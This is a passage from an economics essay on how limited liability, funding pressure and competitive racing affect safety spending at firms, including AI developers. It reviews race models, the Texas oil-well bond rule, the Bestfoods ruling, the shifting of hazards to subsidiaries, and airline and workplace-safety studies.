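In the earlier example, an accident does $10 billion of damage, and the firm with $400 million in assets spends $1 million on care if those assets are all it can lose. If its owners also expect future profits worth $2.1 billion today, an accident would cost them $2.5 billion, so they spend $4 million. If the future profits were worth $22.1 billion, they would spend $14 million, $5 million more than is best for society.

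Owners overspend like this only if bankruptcy takes the company away from them. A firm with such good prospects might instead persuade investors to provide the money to pay its victims. An accident would then cost it $10 billion, and it would spend the right amount on safety, $9 million. Trout thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise money after a disaster, depending on how badly it frightened their investors.

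A firm that is short of cash spends less on care, because the spending makes it more likely to run out of money. Suppose future profits are again worth $2.1 billion, and each $1 million spent on care raises the chance of running out of money by a quarter of a percentage point. That added risk costs the owners another $5.25 million on average. A dollar of care then has an effective price of $6.25, and they spend only $1 million, the same as if they had no future profits to protect. If each $1 million adds a full percentage point, the effective price is $22, and the survival motive pushes spending below $100,000, well under what the judgment-proof model predicts. Because the problem starts with a shortage of money, Evans and Gilpatric prefer minimum asset requirements to compulsory insurance.

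Trout reports that the pattern is the same whether care prevents accidents or limits the damage. The pattern fits accidents that harm strangers better than those that harm customers, because a safer product may sell better and so help the firm survive. Pollution mostly harms strangers, and Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, found that American firms broke their water pollution limits 50% more often as they approached bankruptcy.

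These results assume that a firm's profits cluster around one likely value. A firm launching a major product may instead have two likely outcomes, success and failure, with little in between. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge this possibility, and Trout says that in this case care often rises and falls as a firm's assets grow.

Suppose a startup will earn billions if its next model succeeds and nothing if it flops. After a flop, it would need $300 million to last until the following model. If it has $100 million, it will survive only if the model succeeds. If it has $1 billion, it will survive either way. In both cases, spending a few million dollars on safety won't affect whether it survives the launch. But if it has almost exactly $300 million, the same spending could leave it with too little to survive a flop. An investor who raised a startup's funds from $100 million to $300 million could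 therefore make it less careful.

### A delay before a funding round

Care at an AI developer often takes time as well as money, and time can decide whether a product succeeds. Suppose a startup worth $5 billion could release a model now or test it for another month first. Testing would take 0.2 percentage points off the chance of an accident that ruins the company, which is worth $10 million to its owners. But the delay would add one percentage point to the chance that the startup misses its next funding round and has to close. That would cost the owners $50 million on average, so they release the model now.

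If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the tests would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so society would be better off with them even if they cost $50 million. Bigger damages awards would not change the owners' decision, because the owners cannot lose more than the $5 billion the company is worth.

If a company worth $500 billion with secure funding faces the same choice, cutting its risk of ruin by 0.2 percentage points is worth $1 billion to its owners, and a month's delay doesn't threaten its survival. It will run the tests unless the delay costs more than $1 billion in lost profit.

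The larger company is careful more because its funding is secure than because it is rich. If missing a funding round could close it too, the delay would cost its owners $5 billion, five times what the tests are worth to them. The ratio is the same for the startup, because the cost of the delay and the value of the tests are both proportional to the value of the company. In either company, the owners skip the tests if the delay raises the risk of running out of money by more than the tests lower the risk of ruin.

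An AI developer can be very rich and still depend on its investors. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic has committed to buying about six times as much computing power as its funds on hand would cover, so it may still need to grow fast to pay its bills. Trout similarly argues that a startup growing quickly at a loss may lose its investors if it stalls, and then have to close or sell to owners who will push harder for growth. Trout expects many of these companies to see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than a rare accident.

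### Why a trailing firm may gamble

A firm with secure funding can still be losing to its rivals. Suppose two developers are about to release models, and the developer whose model scores higher on a popular test will win most of the market. The leader expects to score 10 points more than the laggard. Each can use a proven training method or an untried one. For each developer, both methods give the same average score, but scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points for the proven method and 15 for the untried one. The table gives the laggard's chance of winning.

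| | Laggard uses proven method | Laggard uses untried method |
|---|---|---|
| Leader uses proven method | 8% | 26% |
| Leader uses untried method | 26% | 32% |

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the laggard in a race with no fixed end chooses an untried method and the leader a proven one, because each does better that way whatever the other does. Cabral compares this result to the idea in sports that a side that is behind has nothing to lose.

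Leaders are not always so cautious. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), two patient players each play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind. Under one condition, both gamble while the race is close, and one soon becomes dominant. Having many rivals also encourages risk. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton model fund managers competing to finish first. With several competitors, everyone starts by taking as much risk as possible. In the final period, the leader plays safe if its lead is large enough while the others continue as before, so the trailing managers look reckless only because the leader has become more cautious.

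These gambles all affect how well a firm performs, and an untried training method need not endanger anyone else. Skipping safety tests differs because it is certain to save time and puts much of the added risk on other people. That could appeal to a leader that wants to stay ahead as well as to a firm trying to catch up.

### When the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. With probability s the AI is a success, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The larger μ is, the more capability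 matters to winning compared with reducing safety.

Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, and e is 1, so a team dislikes losing as much as it dislikes a disaster. No team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But the risk of disaster also rises by one point in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.2 points. When s is 40%, a win is worth 0.4 to the team, so the extra half point is also worth 0.2 points. The gain and the loss are then equal, and the teams settle at 40% safety, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams.

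Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| How much skill matters (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
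| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability.

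The exception arises because weaker teams choose less safety when information is private. A weak team can win only if every other team is weaker still, which is less likely with more teams. This tendency of weaker teams is close to the worry that laggards will underinvest in safety, though competition mostly keeps the careless teams from winning.

When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the next team. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 30%, and a team with a lead of 1 or more takes no risks. The danger comes from a small lead, which becomes more likely as more teams join.

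In this model, only the winner's AI can do damage, so a trailing team harms nobody, however careless it is. Real developers that trail still sell products and run agents, and the model can't be used to estimate how much harm they would do. It also leaves out courts and customers, and each team makes its choice only once.

### Newer models of leaders and laggards

In some models from 2026, the leader is not always careful and the laggard is not always reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, each of which can pause its work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work) or race towards it at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both are most tempted to race when they are almost level. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake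 it. If the catastrophe looks bad enough, even the laggard pauses.

That last result may not apply to companies. A state counts the damage a catastrophe would do to its own people, while limited liability caps what a company's owners can lose.

In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 race model, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face a common risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model ignorance makes the race safer. The difference probably arises because Fudenberg and Koh's firms, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes them, watch and respond to each other's progress. A firm that cannot see whether its rival has slowed down has less reason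 to slow down itself.

Some experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which put people in pairs and had them choose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a player one step forward. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

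The researchers expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. In an exploratory analysis, people who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with a lead raising the odds of another Unsafe choice. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which can happen just as easily whether a player is ahead or behind.

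Winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe is faster. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test whether people who are behind will endanger others.

### Racing compared with a lack of assets

Trout argues that the pressure to race and survive does more than a lack of assets to make AI developers neglect catastrophic risks. Using 2025 figures, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, while many of the startups plausibly could not. But he doubts that Sam Altman at OpenAI or Elon Musk at xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

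Trout thinks the prize for winning better explains why young AI firms might underinvest in safety. Investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, so they must have expected a very large market. Competition for that market still rewards the everyday reliability that customers can see, but work on preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably give a firm an advantage. Any benefit may also come long after a startup needs its next investment, so fear of failure adds to the pressure from the race.

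The $20 billion threshold favours this ranking. Trout chose it because he was asking what insurance could fix, but much larger disasters are possible. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI firm could pay. Trout's question about Altman and Musk also appeals to intuition, and the answer might differ for a small developer without a famous founder.

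If racing is the main cause, underinvestment in safety may not be limited to young firms. Friedman thinks that any frontier developer that moves resources from capabilities to safety risks losing ground to rivals that don't. He quotes Musk, who said he had been "dragging" his feet on AI until he decided that it would happen with or without him, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". Musk's AI company was young, but he was the richest person in the world. Established firms face the same pressure. Trout cites a *New York Times* headline from December 2022 that described a new chatbot as a "code red" for the search business of Google, which was then 24 years old and highly profitable.

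Insecure funding and pressure from rivals should affect a developer's behavior differently. If funding is the problem, a developer should become more careful once it has raised enough money to last several years, even if it is still behind. If the race is the problem, the new money should make little difference, and the developer should become more careful after it pulls well ahead or its closest rival slows down.

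## Natural experiments: what happens when firms can or cannot escape liability

If a lack of assets makes firms careless, they should take more care when a law stops them from escaping their debts through bankruptcy, and less care when a court ruling makes escape easier. Comparing rich firms with poor ones cannot settle this, because they differ in too many other ways. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a new law or ruling changes how much some firms can lose, but not others, for reasons unrelated to how careful each firm is.

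### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because brine and methane can otherwise leak into groundwater and the air. If the operator goes bankrupt before doing so, the job falls to the state, and the industry calls the well an orphan.

In June 2001, the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond. A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer or bank, that the state will get its money if the operator doesn't pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price of a bond based on whether the operator could cover its environmental costs and on its safety record.

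The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator needed a bond only from its first licence renewal under the new rule. Texas operators renew every year in a month that the state's oil regulator, the Railroad Commission, assigns, so an operator with a March renewal needed a bond eleven months before one with a February renewal. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this staggered start to compare operators that already needed a bond with operators that did not need one yet. Operators could not choose their month, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* finds no significant differences in output or number of leases between those with different months.

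Most Texas operators were small. In the late 1990s, four in five had yearly revenue below about $1.05 million in 2010 dollars, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000. The largest took in more than $2 billion.

The bond requirement drove many small operators out of the industry. The table averages Boomhower's estimates of the share of operators that left each year. Years run from March to February, so 2002 is the year the rule came to apply to every operator.

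| Size of operator | 1998–2001 | 2002 | 2003–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 12% | 28% | 8% |
| Second fifth | 9% | 22% | 7% |
| Middle fifth | 8% | 14% | 5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| Largest fifth | 6% | 7% | 5% |

The operators that left in 2002 were small but not young. Every operator in this table was producing before 1997, so those that left had been in business for at least five years.

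Operators that stayed also changed their behaviour. Among the smallest four fifths, output fell by about 5% when an operator became subject to the rule, while licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. The smallest three fifths also transferred 15.6% of their leases to other operators in the rollout year, compared with 9% in the years before and after. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The largest operators transferred leases at their usual rate.

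Most of the production that small operators gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good. This fits Shavell's argument that firms unable to pay for the accidents they cause take on projects that aren't worth their full cost.

### Fewer orphans and fewer violations

Before the rule, operators that left the industry orphaned about 0.08 wells for each lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. The total number of orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Nearly all of the improvement came from the smallest 80% of operators. The largest 20% had orphaned few wells to begin with, and the change in their rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

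Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes roughly $120,000 in damage, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on many strong assumptions. If it is right, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year.

Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by a third among small operators, after adjusting for the number of leases each held. Large operators showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by about 69% per active drilling rig. That figure covers the whole state because Boomhower could not reliably match many blowout records to an operator.

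The evidence on exits and output is stronger than the evidence on pollution. For exits and output, Boomhower can compare operators whose renewals fell in different months. For violations and blowouts, the study compares the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed, so anything else that changed around then could explain the results. Nobody needed a bond until nine months later. Operators may have improved before then because they knew that insurers would soon examine their records, but Boomhower can't confirm this with the data.

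Two checks make another cause less likely. First, Boomhower reviewed every rule for oil and gas producers that the Railroad Commission adopted or amended in 2001 and 2002. Apart from the bond requirement, they were mainly procedural. Second, Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, where a national shock such as a change in oil prices should have had similar effects. Relative to Louisiana, exits in Texas rose by 7.5 percentage points in the rollout year, and the share of departing operators that orphaned a well fell by 4.6 points. Both results are close to those from Texas alone. Blowouts fell by 51% relative to Louisiana, compared with 66% in the matching estimate without Louisiana. The estimates that use Louisiana are less precise because it has far fewer operators.

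### Better conduct or fewer bad operators

A bond requirement can reduce pollution by making operators more careful or by removing the careless ones. The American Economic Association attributes the fall in violations in Texas partly to better practices and partly to the departure of the small drillers with the worst records.

A rough calculation suggests that departures explain only part of the fall in violations. In 2002, about one in ten of the smaller operators left who would have stayed in a normal year. Suppose they had as many leases each as the operators that stayed, and that those that stayed did not change their behaviour. The departing operators would then need to have broken the rules about six times as often as the rest for violations per lease to fall by a third. They probably had fewer leases than average, since the smallest operators were the most likely to leave, so the true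 ratio would have to be higher. It seems more likely that many of the operators that stayed became more careful, though a few very bad operators could have broken the rules that often.

The fall in orphan wells is harder to divide between causes. Operators that left during the rollout year did so when their old licences ran out, so they never needed a bond. Operators that left later had renewed at least once under the new rule. They had fewer orphan wells, perhaps because the bond gave them a reason to plug their wells or because the operators that intended to walk away had already gone.

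The Texas rule is also an imperfect test of the asset argument, because it did more than guarantee money for the state. It brought in insurers, who charged careless operators more or refused to cover them. Some of the improvement may have come from this scrutiny and would not have happened if operators had simply owned more assets.

### The Supreme Court shields parent companies

A 1998 court ruling changed liability in the opposite direction. Under Superfund, an American law of 1980, the government can make whoever is responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. If the polluter was a subsidiary that couldn't pay, the government might pursue its parent company, but the chances of success depended on where the plant was.

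The United States has regional appeals courts, each covering an area called a circuit. Before *United States v. Bestfoods*, judges in seven of the eleven relevant circuits could make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's pollution if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some circuits, merely had the power to. In the other four, a parent usually had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests in *Bestfoods*. After that, a parent had to pay only if it had committed such abuse or had operated the polluting facility itself.

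The decision reduced how much parent companies in the seven circuits could lose from a subsidiary's pollution. In the earlier model, this is equivalent to lowering y, the assets at stake, from the whole group's wealth to the subsidiary's.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured what happened next. They used the reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on the toxic chemicals they release. Their data covered 1994 to 2003 and included 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. About half of the plants were in the seven affected circuits. They compared these with plants elsewhere that had the same parent, and with plants that used the same chemicals. They focused on ground pollution because that is mostly what Superfund cleanups deal with.

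Over the five years after the decision, the affected plants increased their toxic ground emissions by 5–9% compared with the others. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as the rest. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were polluting more because they were doing less to prevent it, not because they were producing more. Changes to the production process that reduce waste, such as better equipment, became about 15–17% less common in the full sample. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, continued as before.

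The pattern across subsidiaries closely fits the judgment-proof model. A parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay, and pollution increased only at subsidiaries with below-average credit scores.

Among publicly traded parent companies, the increase was about three times as large for those closer to financial distress as for those in better health. Akey and Appel suggest that struggling parents cut spending on pollution control to free up money for more immediate needs, which resembles Ohlrogge's finding about firms approaching bankruptcy. The increase was also concentrated among parents whose executives' pay rose more when the share price became more volatile. Akey and Appel warn that the subsidiaries in these subgroups differed in other ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result.

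Large, established companies also responded to the weaker threat of liability, despite their long histories and reputations with investors. Subsidiaries of listed companies increased their emissions by about 17%, far more than the average for all subsidiaries. Investors seem to have welcomed the change. In the days after the Supreme Court heard arguments in the case, shares of parents with more plants in the affected circuits gained roughly 1% relative to other parents' shares. The decision itself had no such effect, perhaps because investors had already guessed the outcome.

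Subsidiaries' finances also got worse. The proportion with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parent companies may have left less money in their subsidiaries once they had less reason to keep them solvent, which would fit Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's point that companies can choose to have few assets. Akey and Appel did not find a statistically clear increase in subsidiaries going out of business.

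The main threat to the study is that something else may have raised pollution in the seven circuits at about the same time. If a change in the local economy or in attitudes to pollution had been responsible, plants without a parent company should have polluted more as well, and they didn't. The result also holds when Akey and Appel leave out any one circuit, or use only states along the boundary between affected and unaffected areas.

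The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because companies report their own emissions and because nearly 85% of the plant-and-chemical records show no ground emissions. The standard statistical methods for percentage changes don't work well with zeros. But emissions also rose at plants that were already polluting the ground before the decision, so the result does not depend only on plants that started from zero.

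An increase of 5–9% is modest for a ruling that could spare a parent company tens of millions of dollars. Other laws still governed how working plants disposed of their waste, and subsidiaries could still lose everything they owned. Where neither restraint exists, a similar change in liability could have a larger effect.

### Handing the danger to a smaller firm

A company can also reduce its liability without help from a court. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical stopped making a pesticide called Kepone in 1973 and paid a small company, Life Sciences Products, to make it instead. Two former Allied employees owned and ran the new firm, which bought its raw materials from Allied and sold Allied the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency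 fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32, and it never paid.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy, focusing on hazards that take years to cause disease, such as workers' exposure to chemicals that cause cancer. Large companies have a strong reason to pass such work to small firms, because the eventual damages may be enormous and a small firm can close long before anyone falls ill. Using data on the creation of small firms between 1967 and 1980, they linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They concluded that companies' efforts to shed hazardous work might be a significant problem.

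This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A count of new firms doesn't show whether a large company handed any of them its dangerous work. Small firms might also multiply because heavier liability can raise prices in a hazardous industry, and higher prices can attract new firms that could pay for any harm they did.

Any study that compares places with different laws faces another difficulty, because places may adopt a law in response to the problem being studied. Alberini and Austin found this when they examined chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, while the number of American states with strict liability for contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. States with more serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison makes the rule look useless or harmful. Strict liability appeared to make spills less severe only after Alberini and Austin accounted for why states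 adopted it.

They also found signs that large firms were leaving risky work to small ones. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, an earlier study, found that small firms in states with strict liability caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. The liability rule made no difference for spills of halogenated solvents. These results fit the idea that companies shift risky work to firms that can't pay damages, but small firms may simply respond less to liability than large ones do.

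### Selling a well before the bill arrives

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. In a typical year, 8% of the wells changed operators, excluding several large mergers. The wells with the least remaining revenue changed operators most often, and they tended to go to smaller companies.

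Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A large company that keeps a worn-out well will have to pay that. If it sells the well to a company with few assets, the buyer may go bankrupt before plugging it and leave the bill to the public.

*Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) finds that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar idle wells that had not changed hands. Compared with idle wells that large companies kept, those that small companies had owned all along were about 4 points less likely to be plugged, and those that large companies sold to small ones were about 9 points less likely.

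So small companies plug fewer wells in general, and they plug even fewer of the wells they buy from large companies. Large companies may be selling the wells they least want to pay to plug, or choosing buyers with the least intention of plugging them.

Another, innocent explanation is that small companies may have lower running costs and be able to profitably run old wells that large ones would give up. Wells sold to small companies produce less but are more likely to stay in production. Texas Public Radio (2025) also reports that producers sometimes leave idle wells unplugged in case oil prices rise enough to make them useful again.

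Armitage and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. Companies choose whether to buy or sell a well, whereas the Texas bond rule was imposed on them, so wells that change hands may differ from other wells in ways the data don't capture. The study shows that the pattern we would expect if companies were escaping liability is widespread, but it can't establish how much of it comes from that motive.

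The Texas bond rule appears to have been only a partial success. *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), from the Ford School of Public Policy, reports that the financial guarantees states require are often too small to encourage companies to plug their wells. Texas still had thousands of disused wells in 2025, when its legislature sent the governor a bill to place more of the responsibility for them on oil companies.

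### Pollution at the bottom of the corporate ladder

A company that wants to keep control of a dangerous operation can put it in a subsidiary instead of selling it. Many large companies have several layers of subsidiaries, and each subsidiary is a separate company with its own debts. If a plant is three layers down, a victim seeking money from the parent may have to show that the companies in between were responsible too.

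Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, mapped 7,400 American workplaces belonging to the 67 largest US-based chemical manufacturing groups. Only about 6% did heavily polluting work. These sites tended to be in lower layers of their corporate group, especially when the parent was headquartered in a state with strict environmental enforcement. When the parent was in a lenient state, a site's layer was almost unrelated to whether it did heavily polluting work.

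Lee and Bansal also followed 1,186 polluting plants from 2010 to 2019. Each additional layer between a plant and its parent company was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the study's publisher, the Strategic Management Society.

This correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of the Bestfoods ruling. A group may acquire a dirty plant by buying the company that owns it, so the plant starts out in a lower layer without anyone having planned it. Lee and Bansal also suggest that parents spend more on improving the plants closest to them. Earlier research suggested that parents may find it harder to supervise plants many layers away. The link with strict states is harder to explain in these ways, so it is the best evidence that some groups deliberately use layers to shield themselves from liability.

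Corporate layers can protect a parent company's reputation as well as its money. About 30% of the subsidiaries in the study had names quite different from their parent's, so customers of the parent who read about a spill at one of these subsidiaries may never connect the two companies.

### From wells and factories to AI

These studies support the asset argument in the industries where economists could test it. Pollution fell when Texas made it harder for small drillers to escape liability, and rose when the Supreme Court's Bestfoods decision made it easier for parent companies to do so. Neither result was about young firms. Texas lost many small operators that had been in business for years, and the strongest reaction to Bestfoods came from the subsidiaries of listed companies.

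The harms in these studies are frequent, local and easy to measure. Boomhower's data include more than 11,000 violations by Texas operators since 1993. Insurers can use such a record to learn which operators are careless, and researchers can use it to see whether they improve. Some AI harms, such as agents breaking into other people's computer systems, may come to have similar records if governments or insurers start to count them consistently. Nobody can build such a record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and neither natural experiment directly tests whether firms neglect disasters they could never pay for.

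An orphan well also stays in place, on a lease with a known operator. Harm from an AI system can be much harder to trace, so a similar bond rule might do less good.

The comparison with AI companies also depends on the size of the firms. For two in five Texas operators, plugging one well at today's prices could cost more than they used to earn in a year. The comparison is reasonable for a small AI company whose product does ordinary damage. A frontier developer with billions of dollars is judgment-proof only against a much larger disaster, unless it has put its assets out of victims' reach.

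Boomhower points out that a firm could escape liability by pledging all its assets to lenders who had the right to be paid before victims. In Texas, lenders don't have that right, because the state's claim for environmental costs comes ahead of theirs. People harmed by an AI system would usually have no such priority, so they might find little left to collect if the developer had borrowed heavily against its computers and other property.

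A rich developer could also follow the chemical companies and put risky work in a subsidiary. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, a company worth $500 billion would spend $9 million on care. If it ran its agents through a subsidiary with $100 million, and no court would make the parent pay, only $100 million would be at stake. If it also had no reputation to worry about, it would spend nothing on care, like a poor start-up. A company of any age or wealth can set up such a subsidiary at any time.

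AI developers may find it harder than chemical companies did to use subsidiaries to escape liability. Limited liability does not protect a parent company from claims over its own conduct. If the parent trained the model and ran it on its own computers, victims could sue the parent for its own carelessness, even if a subsidiary handled the sales.

A parent company is better protected from liability when the developer itself is the subsidiary. The parent could then own all of the developer's shares, appoint its directors, approve its budgets and set its general policies without paying for its accidents. According to Akey and Appel, the Supreme Court in Bestfoods treated all of these as normal oversight that does not make a parent liable under Superfund.

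## Statistical studies of firm age, finances and accidents

To find out whether young firms are more dangerous than old ones, researchers have compared the accident records of firms that differ in profit, debt, size or age. The Texas bond rule and the Bestfoods ruling did not show this. Such comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than a sudden change in the law, but they cover harm to passengers, workers and customers as well as strangers.

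### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Rose estimated how an airline's accidents per flight varied with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing cause and effect, since a crash can reduce profits. Rose adjusted for the year, average flight length, foreign and Alaskan flying, and the total miles the airline had flown since 1954.

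When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was about 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. That estimate is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. The same airline tends to have more accidents after a year of low profits. Some managers may be good at both making money and avoiding crashes, but that would explain only why profitable airlines are safer than others, not why an airline's own accident rate changes with its profits.

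The link was strongest at the smaller airlines. In the same-airline comparison, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with nearly 3% fewer accidents at small airlines and nearly 2% fewer at midsize ones. At large airlines the figure was under 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Accidents are so rare that these differences between size groups could be due to chance. Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident and are almost 30 times as common. From 1981 to 1986, an extra point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2–3% fewer at midsize ones. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so any difference may partly reflect how willing they are to report.

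Rose's small airlines included both young and old firms. New York Air started after the government deregulated the industry in 1978, while some Alaskan airlines were already flying in the 1950s. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money or may face closer inspection, but could not tell whether a shortage of cash, limited liability or concern for reputation explained the link.

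Other researchers have had mixed results. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that Evans (1989) found almost the same relationship between profits and accidents among nearly 100 airlines. Golbe (1986) found no significant relationship among 11 of the largest airlines in the 1960s, perhaps because the sample was small and left out the smaller airlines. A later finding is harder to reconcile with Rose's. According to Brigham Young University, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's profit and its goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If that is right, an airline close to its profit goal may be more dangerous than one far below it.

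### Debt, cash and injuries in other industries

Filer and Golbe (2003), in *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety*, used records from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, to compare plants in thirteen large industries from 1972 to 1987. Higher margins went with safer workplaces, but only among firms whose margins were very low. Among firms with fairly low margins, those with more debt had safer workplaces, which is the opposite of what one might expect. One possible explanation is that lenders will lend heavily to a barely profitable firm only if it is well run.

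Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found instead that injury rates rise with debt. Their injury data came from an annual survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (Carrier Management, 2016). Injuries also rose after unexpected drops in a firm's cash flow and fell after unexpected gains. The cash-flow results are better evidence of cause than a comparison of indebted firms with others, because firms choose how much to borrow but not whether their cash flow changes unexpectedly.

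Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, so poor safety seems to hurt owners as well as workers. This fits better with the survival model, in which a firm short of cash cuts safety even when doing so harms its future, than with a model in which a firm profits by not compensating its victims.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts usually include covenants, which are promises about the borrower's finances. When a borrower breaks one, its lenders gain more say over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the cost-cutting that follows can worsen working conditions.

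The pattern extends to customer safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and severe. Their tests included two outside events that cut cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a firm that finds and admits a fault may be more careful than one that keeps quiet. But if struggling firms avoid recalls to save money, the true link between debt and dangerous products is stronger than the study measured.

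### New airlines

Deregulation made it much easier to start an American airline, and economists soon began comparing new airlines with established ones. The newcomers looked no worse in their overall accident rates. Rose reports that Kanafani and Keeler (1989) studied 25 newcomers in 1982–85 and found that being new did not significantly predict an airline's accident rate. Newcomers also did not do significantly worse in federal inspections. Evans studied 105 airlines and, after adjusting for other differences, estimated that the newcomers' accident rate was 44% of the established airlines' rate. Evans suggested that regulators might have been watching the newcomers more closely.

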